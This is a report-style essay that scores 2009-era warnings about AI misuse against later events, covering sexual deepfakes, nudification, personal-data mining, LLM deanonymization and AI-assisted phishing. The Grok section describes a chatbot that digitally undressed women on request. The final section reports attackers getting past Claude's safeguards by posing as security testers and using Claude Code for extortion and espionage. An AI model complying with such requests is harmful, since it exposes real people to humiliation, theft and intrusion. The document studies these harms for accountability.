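In December 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole reported in Motherboard, Vice's technology magazine, that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting famous women's faces onto performers in pornographic films. Daisy Ridley, Gal Gadot and Taylor Swift were among the first victims, according to KQED.

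The usual method relied on three neural networks. The first, the encoder, reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers. The other two, the decoders, turn such a list back into a picture. One decoder practises only on pictures of the celebrity, and the other only on pictures of the performer. If E is the encoder, C the celebrity's decoder and P the performer's, training adjusts all three until

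- C(E(x)) looks like x, for every picture x of the celebrity;
- P(E(y)) looks like y, for every picture y of the performer.

Both decoders use the same encoder's numbers, so those numbers come to describe things that vary in both sets of pictures, such as the angle of the head, the light, and whether the mouth is open. The celebrity's decoder can memorize whatever stays the same across her pictures, such as the shape of her nose.

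To make the fake, the program takes a frame of the performer, y, and computes C(E(y)). The encoder, E, encodes the performer's pose and expression, such as a head turned to the left with the eyes half closed, and the celebrity's decoder, C, generates her face in that position. The program pastes the result into the frame and repeats this for every frame. Nobody has to label pictures or build a face model by hand, as the Face2Face team had done.

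Cole told an interviewer that the process used hundreds of photographs and took a few hours. Actresses were easy targets because so many pictures of them are online, but the method works equally well on anyone who appears in enough photographs. In January 2018 another Reddit user released FakeApp, which, according to Lifehacker Australia, let people without technical skills make the videos. Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) reported that within weeks Motherboard found users collecting pictures from social media to make videos of women they knew. A law journal's post from the time, *"Deepfakes" Technology and Pornography Laws*, mentions a program downloaded 100,000 times in less than a month.

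Some of the reaction was exaggerated. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and adviser to a campaign against online sexual abuse, told Rolling Stone in *Face-Swapping Porn* that "as of next year" everybody might have a fake sex video of themselves in circulation. The technology wasn't yet easy enough to use for that. In autumn 2019 Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold deepfake detection, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018. It classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography, and every victim on the pornographic sites it examined was a woman. Nearly all were actresses or singers, though a count of public websites would miss a video that a man made of a colleague and sent to his friends.

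### From hundreds of photographs to one

Face swaps needed many photos of the victim and a suitable film, whereas "nudification" tools, which Euronews (2026) describes as manipulating ordinary photos, need only one clothed photo. An early example, the app DeepNude, went on sale in June 2019 and worked only on pictures of women. Its maker withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but copies and imitations followed.

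These tools need so little because their makers have already trained them on pictures of many other bodies. The program keeps the victim's face and surroundings and invents the rest. Voice cloning had become easier in the same way. The general-purpose image generators that spread from 2022 removed most of the remaining work. By December 2025, consumer tools had pushed the technical barrier "almost to zero" and produced polished video in minutes, according to *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (Lyu, 2025).

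It's hard to say how many deepfakes there are now. Lyu, a computer scientist who works on detection, cites an estimate from the security firm DeepStrike of about 500,000 online in 2023 and 8 million in 2025, "with annual growth nearing 900%". These figures are inconsistent, since a sixteenfold rise over two years is a fourfold rise each year, or 300% annual growth. A large increase is believable, but the specific figures are unreliable.

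The sexual share is also uncertain. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that up to 95% of all deepfakes are sexual and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. The 95% figure is so close to Deeptrace's that it may well describe the deepfakes of several years ago, before millions of people began making fake videos as jokes and advertisements. There is less reason to doubt the 99% figure.

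Website traffic suggests that demand for nudification extends beyond hobbyists with graphics cards. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that the ten leading nudification sites had over 38 million visits in October 2026, more than six million of them from the EU. However, one person can visit many times, and some visitors leave without making anything.

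### Children and schools

Teenagers have easy access to the tools and to photographs of their classmates. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, surveyed high-school students in 2024, and 15% had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school during the previous school year. Hundreds of students can hear about the same picture, so the number of victims is much smaller. Thorn, which works against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. If that is roughly right, the United States has around two million victims in that age group, and hardly any of them are public figures.

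Two organisations publish the best-known figures on AI-made child abuse imagery, and they count very different things. Trained analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, look at each item and decide whether it is criminal under UK law. They identified 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The true number is higher, because they can count only what they come across.

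The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports from technology companies in the United States, has much larger numbers. It received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024, and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that the total for 2025 had passed a million and that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had gathered to train AI. Those reports concern training data, not images that somebody made with AI. The foundation's count is several hundred times smaller, but it is much better evidence of misuse.

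### Grok

Until the end of 2025, someone who wanted to digitally undress a stranger in a photograph generally had to find a tool for it. Then users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would do it on request, often in a public reply to the woman's own post. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) attributes the problem to a loophole opened by an update to Grok's image-editing tools.

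The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexual images in eleven days around the new year, including about 20,000 of children (Eunews, 2026). The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, counted people in underwear and swimwear, and did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. So the number of victims could be far below 3 million. But if only one image in a hundred showed a real person who hadn't agreed to it, that would still be 30,000 images, about twice the number of deepfake videos Deeptrace could find on the internet in 2019.

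In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. No one in the early discussions of fake video had imagined that a large company would itself offer the service for free inside a social network.

### The laws

The United States acted first. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law deals mainly with publication, so it does little about images that their makers keep private.

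European Union lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to ban AI nudification tools, following what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) called global outrage over Grok. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system that produces realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child abuse material. Kitson notes that companies offering AI systems must build in adequate safeguards, which means the ban can apply to general chatbots like Grok as well as specialised apps.

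Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission said in a press release, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, that it had asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading. On the afternoon the ban began, nine of the ten leading sites were still online, and the only one that seemed to be offline was subject to Estonian law. That was too soon to judge enforcement, but the ban itself came nine years after the first Reddit videos.

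### Did the warnings name the right victims?

Experts mostly did not foresee deepfakes. Those who discussed fake video in 2016 expected the victims to be politicians, defendants and viewers. The first victims were famous actresses and singers, and within weeks they included women who were not public figures. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the EU ban through the European Parliament, described those affected as "overwhelmingly women".

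Experts also made a deeper mistake about how the harm works. A fake speech does damage only if people believe it, but a fake nude humiliates a schoolgirl even if everyone who sees it knows that a classmate made it with an app. Watermarks and detection software, the remedies that computer scientists kept proposing, help against fake speeches but do almost nothing about fake nudes.

Experts were slow to adjust even after the evidence appeared. Five months after Cole's report, *Forging Voices and Faces*, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, listed the dangers as fake statements by world leaders, fake videos of chief executives, tricked voice locks and blackmail. In The Register's *Uh oh! Here's yet more AI that creates creepy fake talking heads* (June 2018), Thies said he was aware of the ethical implications of his work. The paper the article covered, which he had co-written, recommended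 invisible watermarks. That October, Matthias Nießner and Thies described in *EU Commission* (2018) how they had shown Face2Face in Brussels at a conference on protecting elections. When Nießner, who had worked on Face2Face with Thies, released a detector in 2019, the Technical University of Munich's *Spotting fake videos with artificial intelligence* (2019) presented it as a way to check whether politicians had said what they appeared to say.

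The danger these experts described was real. Thieves used fake video of Arup's executives to rob the company, and deepfakes of politicians have circulated in several elections. The experts' warning wasn't wrong just because sexual deepfakes of women turned out to be more common. But a government that relied on it in 2016 would have prepared for forged speeches and had no plan to help those women.

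Few of these statements can be scored. Thies had the expertise and spoke under his own name, but he warned of a high risk of "image manipulation" without saying who would be hurt or how, so his warning is too vague to score and has no lag. The AI100 passage on entertainment contains no warning about forgery. Holmes and colleagues were warning about conventional computer graphics, not AI. The Newcastle warning would have counted as a hit if it had appeared five months earlier. The first known sexual deepfakes followed it by seven months, although their makers used video, not virtual reality.

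Sexual deepfakes therefore count as a harm without a scorable warning, so there is no lag between warning and harm to measure. The Reddit videos appeared 21 months after Face2Face. Deeptrace's count then grew by more than 6,700 videos in less than a year, so the harm had reached thousands of cases a year within two years of the first reports. Voice-cloning fraud has not been shown to have reached that scale more than seven years after its first reported case.

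AI's contribution also looks much larger here than in telephone fraud. People were pasting faces onto naked bodies long before 2017, and *AI can now create fake porn, making revenge porn even more complicated* (Henry, Powell and Flynn, 2018) compared the new software with effects that film studios already had. But a convincing picture used to take skill and patience, and a convincing video took a studio. A fraudster without a cloned voice can still send a text message posing as a bank, whereas a 14-year-old without a nudification app usually had no other way to produce a realistic nude of a classmate. Nobody has measured the difference, but probably only a small part of the present harm would have happened without AI.

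## Was personal data mined against people as warned?

People have used mined personal data to detain, expose and rob others, so the harm experts warned of in 2009 did occur. AI played a smaller part in it than in deepfakes. Several of the worst cases required only a database and a company willing to sell access to it. The buyers were often governments, although the newspaper version of the warning was about criminals.

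### The warnings of 2009

The AAAI panel's fullest warning about personal data came from Horvitz and Selman, who imagined malware that would study its victims for a long time before harming them. For defence, they wanted research on intrusion detection and on user modelling, in which software builds a model of the person using it. The panel also saw promise in using AI to protect privacy.

The question in The New York Times about criminals mining smartphones was narrower, with no mention of what they would do with the information.

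Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon and a member of the panel, told the newspaper that the meeting had made him want to speak out about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives". That December he did so in "Mining Our Reality", a short essay in Science. He wrote that researchers were starting to apply machine learning to live records of where people go, whom they talk to and what they do. He said a phone company and a hospital could combine their records to warn people who had been near someone with an infectious disease, but that pooling such data also created privacy risks on a scale nobody had faced before. He proposed methods that learn from data without gathering it in one place, and a public debate about who should own it.

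In *Peeping HALs*, Calo (2010), a law professor, offered a way to separate the harm of having the data from the harm of analysing it, which none of these statements does. He argued that AI had traditionally threatened privacy by replacing human watchers, which allows surveillance on a previously impractical scale. He cited the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who suggested in 1976 that many governments did little surveillance only because it "takes so much manpower", since somebody had to listen to every tapped call.

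If Calo is right, AI matters most for speech, pictures and text that a person would otherwise have to go through, and much less for data already in a table. For example, anyone with a list of phones, times and coordinates can sort it to find out who slept at a given address.

### Identifying strangers from their faces

Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman presented three experiments at a security conference in 2011 and reported them in full in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014). They used PittPatt, a commercial face-recognition program that Google later bought.

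In the first experiment, they tried to find the real names of people on a dating site where members used pseudonyms. They used a search engine, without logging in to Facebook, to collect the main photographs from 274,540 Facebook profiles that seemed to belong to people in one North American city. PittPatt detected 110,984 faces in them. They then took 5,818 dating profiles from the same city, of which 4,959 had a detectable face. Comparing more than 500 million pairs of faces took about 15 hours on four processor cores.

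Nobody knew the daters' real names, so human graders judged the best match for each profile. At least two-thirds of the graders saw a definite or likely match for 369 profiles (6.3%), and a majority did for 610 (10.5%). Acquisti and colleagues concluded that about one member in ten was identifiable. Some of those matches may have been lookalikes, and the graders agreed with each other only moderately. However, the researchers used just one Facebook photograph per person, and many of the daters probably weren't in the Facebook set.

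In the second experiment, on a college campus, 93 passers-by each sat for three webcam pictures and then filled in a survey while computers compared their faces with 262,130 photographs from the college's Facebook network. All three graders agreed on a match for 31% of the participants, and each search took about three seconds of computing. The program found one participant in a friend's photograph, although he had predicted that his privacy settings would defeat the search.

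In the third experiment, Acquisti and colleagues tried to learn more about the people they had identified. They invited 29 of them to a follow-up survey, and 18 answered. The researchers had correctly guessed about three-quarters of these people's interests from their profiles. They also used dates and places of birth to predict the first five digits of their Social Security numbers, which Americans use to prove who they are. They got the digits right within two attempts for three of the 18 people. The sample is tiny, but random guesses would succeed within two attempts only 0.0028% of the time.

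Acquisti and colleagues expected two businesses to follow. Search engines might index faces as they index text, and the largest internet companies might sell identification to governments, corporations or "the shop on the corner of the street". Acquisti also described the experiments to a US Senate committee in July 2012.

### Predicting private traits from Facebook likes

Searching by face can find information that someone has already posted, but Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tried to predict things that people had not posted. Their paper, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used Facebook "likes", the clicks with which users endorse a band, a film or a joke. Likes were public by default at the time. The researchers had the likes of 58,466 American volunteers, an average of about 170 per person. For some volunteers they also had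 profile details, personality and intelligence test results, or survey answers on matters such as drug use.

The researchers arranged the data in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes, with a 1 where the person had clicked and a 0 elsewhere. They used singular-value decomposition, a standard technique, to reduce the columns to 100 composite scores (30 for traits with less data), each reflecting likes that tend to occur together. They then predicted each trait from those scores using regression, a basic statistical method. To test the model, they fitted it on nine-tenths of the people, tried it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until everyone had been in the test group.

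The model distinguished black from white Americans in 95% of cases, gay from straight men in 88%, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, and lesbian from straight women in 75%. It correctly predicted whether a person's parents had separated before the person turned 21 in 60% of cases. Few of these predictions relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking curly fries.

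These percentages are a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. An AUC of 88% means that, given one gay man and one straight man chosen at random, the model has an 88% chance of giving the gay man the higher score. It doesn't mean that the model is right 88% of the time when it judges one man on his own. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

Suppose a model gives two gay men scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three straight men scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six possible pairs of one gay and one straight man. The gay man with 0.9 scored higher than all three straight men, and the one with 0.4 scored higher than two. The model ordered five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 83%.

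Identifying individual gay men in a large group is much harder. Of every 1,000 men in the sample, 43 were gay. With an AUC of 88%, a typical cut-off might correctly flag 80% of the gay men and wrongly flag 20% of the straight men. That would be 34 gay men and 191 straight men in every 1,000, so about 85% of the flagged men would be straight.

A list like that can still be useful to an advertiser, but in some countries it could endanger the men on it, including any listed by mistake. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies, governments or even a person's Facebook friends could infer such traits without consent, and that a prediction, "even if incorrect", could threaten someone's freedom or life.

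### Cambridge Analytica

A company was attempting something similar within about 15 months. In June 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge, where Kosinski and Stillwell also worked, agreed to supply personality scores to the parent company of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed his quiz app. Facebook then let apps collect data about their users' friends, and it later estimated that Kogan might have obtained data on up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. The story became a worldwide scandal in March 2018.

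Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, carried out the most thorough investigation, examining the company's equipment and internal messages. In October 2020 the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told Parliament that the company had mostly used familiar methods and widely available software. Its models had some success with people whose data was used to build them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of its own staff doubted them. She also found that the company had done no work on the Brexit referendum beyond initial enquiries.

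The scandal confirmed the warning about companies but gave little support to the idea that the predictions were powerful. Kogan needed machine learning to turn likes into personality scores, but the scores don't seem to have been very useful. He needed only a quiz and Facebook's permission to collect the data. Regulators punished the data collection, and the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking its privacy promises. Whether such advertising changes votes is a separate question about political persuasion.

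### Police and governments

Clearview AI, an American start-up, built the business that Acquisti and colleagues had predicted. Kashmir Hill revealed in the New York Times in January 2020 that the company had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook and other websites without asking anyone. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get back other pictures of that person, with links to their sources. The company said that more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using the service in the previous year. Clearview was a little-known firm, whereas Acquisti and colleagues had expected the seller to be one of the largest internet companies.

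Checking one face against three billion photographs required AI. The graders in the dating-site experiment took about 14 seconds to compare two faces, and a person working at that speed would need almost 12 million hours to finish the search.

Much police use of Clearview, such as identifying child abusers, isn't misuse. Police relying on it have also arrested the wrong people. Randal Quran Reid spent six days in jail in Georgia in 2022 after a Louisiana sheriff's office relied on a Clearview match to accuse him of theft in a state he said he had never visited. His arrest was an error, so it counts as an accident rather than misuse. But Clearview deliberately collected billions of images of people's faces, and privacy regulators in several European countries have fined it for doing so.

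Many phone apps record the phone's location and pass it to advertising companies, and brokers resell it. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. In February 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Department of Homeland Security was instead buying location data on millions of phones from a broker and using it to find people for immigration enforcement. Officials drew a boundary on a map and listed the phones inside it, using a database query that needs no AI.

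The closest match to Horvitz and Selman's description comes from Xinjiang, in western China, where police collected data about individuals over a long period and the authorities then interned thousands of them. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines checkpoint records, phone contents, electricity use and other information about residents, and flags people as suspicious. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps.

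The platform may have used little artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app that feeds it and reported in 2019 that much of the logic seemed to consist of simple conditions, such as telling an officer to investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner. Face recognition helped at the checkpoints, but the flagging seems to have depended mostly on a large police force and a lot of data.

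### Criminals and stalkers

Stalkers were using face search before Clearview became available to American police. FindFace, a Russian app launched in early 2016, matched photographs of faces with profiles on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. That April, users of the message board Dvach searched it with pictures of women who had appeared in pornography, found their real names, and sent the pictures to the women's relatives and friends. They needed face recognition to do this because they started with only the women's faces.

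A stalker who knows a person's name doesn't need AI to find them. In June 2025 a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home. According to court papers, the suspect's notebooks listed 11 "people search" websites, which sell home addresses. In 2021 a Catholic news site, The Pillar, used commercially available app data to track a senior American priest's phone to gay bars, and he resigned. The analysis required only the data and a few places where the priest was known to stay.

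Fraudsters have bought statistical predictions as well as names. Epsilon, one of the largest American marketing companies, agreed in 2021 to pay $150 million after admitting that employees had knowingly sold consumer lists to people who ran fraudulent mailings. Epsilon had used data modelling to pick the consumers most likely to respond. The sales began in July 2008, a year before Horvitz and Selman wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody was yet using AI for malevolent purposes. The fraud was less sophisticated than what they had in mind, because the models scored millions of people on a single tendency without building a detailed profile of anyone.

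Criminals did eventually mine smartphones with AI, in a way that nobody had described in 2009. People who own cryptocurrency often keep a screenshot of the recovery phrase that unlocks their account. In 2023 the security company Trend Micro described CherryBlos, Android malware from that April that used text recognition to search a victim's pictures for such phrases. Kaspersky, another security company, found similar code in 2025 in apps on both Google's and Apple's official stores. It called the malware SparkCat and counted more than 242,000 downloads of the infected Android apps. Both companies sell protection against malware, and a download isn't a theft, so the number of victims is unknown. AI was useful because the thieves would otherwise have had to look through every victim's photographs themselves. (Criminals have also used AI to sort stolen company data for extortion, which belongs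 with break-ins.)

### Naming anonymous writers

Ordinary prose was much harder to mine than faces or coordinates, and until recently a skilled investigator needed hours to identify the person behind an anonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with web search on this task. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names and links from the profiles and prompted the model to identify each person. It identified 226 correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

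Lermen and colleagues also matched LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the system to be right in 99% of its answers, it found 45% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. Both results probably overstate how well the attack works, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide.

Anthropic provided a better test when it published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues judged that they had identified nine of 33 scientists. Across the whole collection, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 identifiable interviews and *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports 43, a much lower rate of about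 3 to 4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has the interviewees' names to check against, so all of these counts rest on the researchers' own checking. Scientists are probably easier to identify because they describe work that they have also published.

By the spring of 2026, a model could sometimes identify a writer from a passage without searching. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave several chatbots unpublished passages of her own. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she described how Claude named her even from an attempt at film criticism, a kind of writing she had never published. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), passages of 150 words were enough, but Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

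*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether AI models could identify the writer of an anonymous text. It used 15,136 unpublished, anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, kept by a researcher who had chaired it. Claude Fable 5.2 saw one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates, and named the reviewer 55% of the time. In a sample of 2,000 reviews, adding the conference's public list of reviewers to the prompt raised the rate from 55% to 76%.

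The same model identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. It succeeded 69% of the time for users with more than 500 posts in the past year. It almost never identified people whose writing was not in its training data. For users it rated as completely unfamiliar, it was right in all five repeated runs for only 0.4% of comments. Its confidence ratings helped show which answers were reliable, as answers with a rating of at least 25% were correct 87% of the time.

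Lermen and colleagues argue that models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly lower the cost. That seems right for an agent that searches the web, but it explains the conference reviews less well, since hardly anyone could recognise thousands of colleagues from a single review each. AI is essential in both cases, because the text had been online for years and did not by itself reveal who wrote it. But these are all tests by researchers and journalists, so they establish a capability, not a first case of misuse.

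### Right about the harm, wrong about the culprit?

The experts are often said to have foreseen the harm but blamed the wrong people, and there is good evidence for this view. In most of the largest cases, lawful companies collected and sold the data, and government agencies were among their best customers. A police chief who read the newspaper in 2009 would have prepared for phone thieves without considering his own department's data purchases.

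But the reference to criminals comes from Markoff's article. Horvitz and Selman also listed organisations and hostile governments, Acquisti and colleagues expected companies to sell identification to governments, and Kosinski and colleagues named both companies and governments. The 2009 wording was still misleading, because "malevolent" and "hostile" suggest a foreign enemy or a criminal rather than a data broker with a sales contract or a government acting against its own citizens.

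The panel's bigger mistake was to expect the danger to come from machines that learn and reason. Collecting location data and home addresses was enough to create the danger, and the system in Xinjiang may have relied mostly on simple rules. Intrusion detection, one of the defences the panel recommended, doesn't help when a company sells the data willingly. Mitchell came closest in 2009, because he saw that the risk began when someone pooled the records.

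### Verdicts and lags

| Warning | Verdict | Lag to first case | Lag to thousands of cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone question, July 2009 | Hit | Almost 14 years | Not established |
| Horvitz and Selman, August 2009 | Partial hit | Just under 8 years | Just under 8 years |
| Mitchell, December 2009 | Too vague to score | None | None |
| Acquisti and colleagues, 2011 | Hit | Under 5 years | About 8 years |
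| Kosinski and colleagues, 2013 | Partial hit | About 15 months | About 15 months |

The smartphone question is a narrow hit. Criminals have used AI to mine phones in more than one campaign, and text recognition made the thefts practical. This score relies on a journalist's paraphrase and two security companies' accounts of malware. It would be a partial hit if the misuse of location data were treated as the real fulfilment, because those cases involved different culprits and AI played little part.

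Horvitz and Selman's warning counts as a partial hit because of what happened in Xinjiang. The government there built up long-term records on individuals and then acted against them, detaining enough people in a single week to pass the highest grade for scale. But police officers rather than software carried out the detentions, and AI may have added little. The warning also came from the same discussion as the smartphone question, so the two are not independent successes.

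Mitchell identified the right problem but named no culprit and no particular injury, which leaves nothing to check.

Acquisti and colleagues made the prediction that most clearly came true, as shown by two cases in which face recognition was essential. Strangers used face search to expose women in April 2016, and by early 2020 Clearview's customers had run nearly 500,000 searches, according to company records that BuzzFeed News obtained.

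Kosinski and colleagues correctly identified who would misuse personal data, and little more than a year later a company was scoring millions of people's personalities. Their warning is only a partial hit because the British investigation found that the company's predictions were probably poor, and because no one has shown that they harmed anyone beyond the loss of privacy.

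## Did AI come to be used for phishing and break-ins?

Criminals and government hackers now use AI to break into computer systems and write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful links. The first serious break-ins on record that used AI happened in the summer of 2025, about 16 years after the AAAI panel's warning. By November 2026, security agencies in several European countries had reported attacks by AI agents, programs that use a model to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

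### Warnings about intelligent malware

An ordinary computer virus in 2009 followed fixed instructions. It tried to exploit the weaknesses its author knew about, and it failed if a network had none of them. The learning malware that Horvitz and Selman imagined could have found its own ways to do harm. They wanted new work on security and cryptography, in addition to the defences related to personal data.

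Horvitz returned to the subject in 2015 with Dietterich, but they mainly discussed attacks on AI systems. Their *Rise of Concerns About AI* also presents AI as a defence, since a program can learn to recognise malware.

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might build a malicious AI on purpose, including militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and "black hats" (hackers who steal information or destroy computer systems). Most of the paper concerns AI powerful enough to take over markets or topple governments. But it also raises a more practical worry, that widely available open-source AI might let people without much technical skill turn a safe product into a harmful one. Pistono and Yampolskiy admitted that they did not know how to prevent this.

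### Two demonstrations in Las Vegas

On 4 August 2016, Seymour and Tully, two data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, showed security professionals a program that wrote phishing messages on Twitter. They explained in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* that the program sorted users by their public profiles and chose those who seemed easy to fool or especially valuable to an attacker. It then sent each of them a tweet on a subject they often posted about, with a link that recorded whether they clicked.

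The program could write tweets with either a Markov model or a neural network. A Markov model chooses each word based only on the word before it. If it was trained on the phrase "the cat in the hat", it can follow "the" with either "cat" or "hat" every time, so it may write "the cat in the cat in the hat". The neural network also took into account earlier words in the sentence. It wrote better tweets but needed more data and more time to train.

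In tests on 90 users, between 30% and 66% clicked. Seymour and Tully compared this with 5–14% for mass phishing and 45% for hand-written phishing aimed at particular targets. The comparison is weak because the other figures came from separate studies, two of them ten years old, and no one sent hand-written tweets to a similar group of users. The program had also picked people who seemed likely to click, so its writing may explain only part of the click rate.

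Twitter also helped, because its users expected short messages and bad grammar. Earlier in 2016, another researcher had sent phishers 41 machine-written emails, and only two got a response. Seymour and Tully attributed this to English that was noticeably different from a person's.

According to Computerworld, the two men, both PhD students, wrote their program in about two months and released it with a deliberate defect to limit misuse. McGill University (2016) noted the next day that there was no reason to think criminals had anything similar.

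The same evening, also in Las Vegas, the American military research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. With no human help, seven computer systems found flaws in software that was new to them, repaired their own copies and exploited the flaws in their rivals' copies. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. It then entered a contest against teams of human hackers and came last.

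The contest showed that in 2016 a machine could find and exploit some software flaws unaided. However, the software ran on a simplified operating system that the organisers had built for the contest, and the competing machines relied more on systematic ways of testing programs than on machine learning. Expert teams had spent years developing these machines, and a thief could not readily have used one against a bank.

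### Language models learn to write the bait

Large language models, which learn to write from enormous amounts of text, let attackers write phishing emails in good English. In 2021 a team from Singapore's government technology agency sent phishing emails to 200 colleagues, some written by people and some with the help of GPT-3, an early large language model. The emails written with GPT-3 drew more clicks. In October 2023 IBM's security researchers got the opposite result at a healthcare company, where 14% of employees clicked on the human email and 11% on the AI one. But the human email took about 16 hours to prepare, compared with five minutes for the AI one.

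In a 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers, Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues used AI to research each target as well as to write the phishing email. 12% of recipients clicked on a generic phishing email, 54% on a personalised one by human experts, and 54% on a personalised one that AI produced without human help. With only about 25 people in each group, the two 54% figures could easily have differed by several points, but their difference from the generic email's 12% is too large to be chance.

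These experiments suggest that by 2024 AI could write phishing emails about as well as people, and much more cheaply. They provide little evidence of how often criminals used it. The first good evidence of real use came in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI said they had found that hackers working for four governments were using OpenAI's models. Iranian and North Korean groups had asked for text that was probably meant for phishing. Both companies described the uses they found as limited, and Microsoft had seen no particularly new kind of attack.

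### Why the first serious cases took so long

For most of the period after 2009, nobody had the intelligent malware that Horvitz and Selman described. Machine learning could sort data but could not analyze an unfamiliar network and plan the next step. Each new use also needed its own program, as the AI100 panel observed in 2016, and breaking into a computer system would have required several.

Criminals had little reason to pay for AI tools. Mass phishing cost almost nothing, and in the study that Seymour and Tully cited, nearly half the targets fell for hand-written messages. Networks also had many ordinary weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and outdated software.

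The quiet period continued when chatbots that wrote better than earlier systems began to spread in late 2022. They could draft an email or explain code, but a person still had to carry out the attack. By 2025, models could run software themselves, read the result and decide on the next step, and companies were selling this ability to programmers. Anyone who could describe a goal in ordinary language could now attempt attacks that had required a trained hacker.

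Some early misuse may also have gone undetected. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies that inspect their customers' activity, and they have published their findings regularly only since 2024. A hacker who ran a model on his own computer before then would probably have left no sign that AI was involved.

In January 2024 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The forecast was probably right about the direction, but the "marked rise" that the agency later reported began in September 2026, about seven months after the two years ended.

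### Extortion and espionage in 2025

The first large case to become public was an extortion campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. According to The Japan Times (2025), a hacker used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model write and run programs, against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. He stole medical and financial records, among other data, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency. He also used the model to analyse victims' finances to help him decide how much to demand. The total paid, if anyone paid, is not public.

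In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a case closer to the wording of the 2009 warning. Malware called LameHug sent requests to a language model over the internet and ran the commands it returned. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The malware was simple, but its author didn't have to write every instruction in advance.

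A more ambitious operation followed within weeks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group working for the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts.

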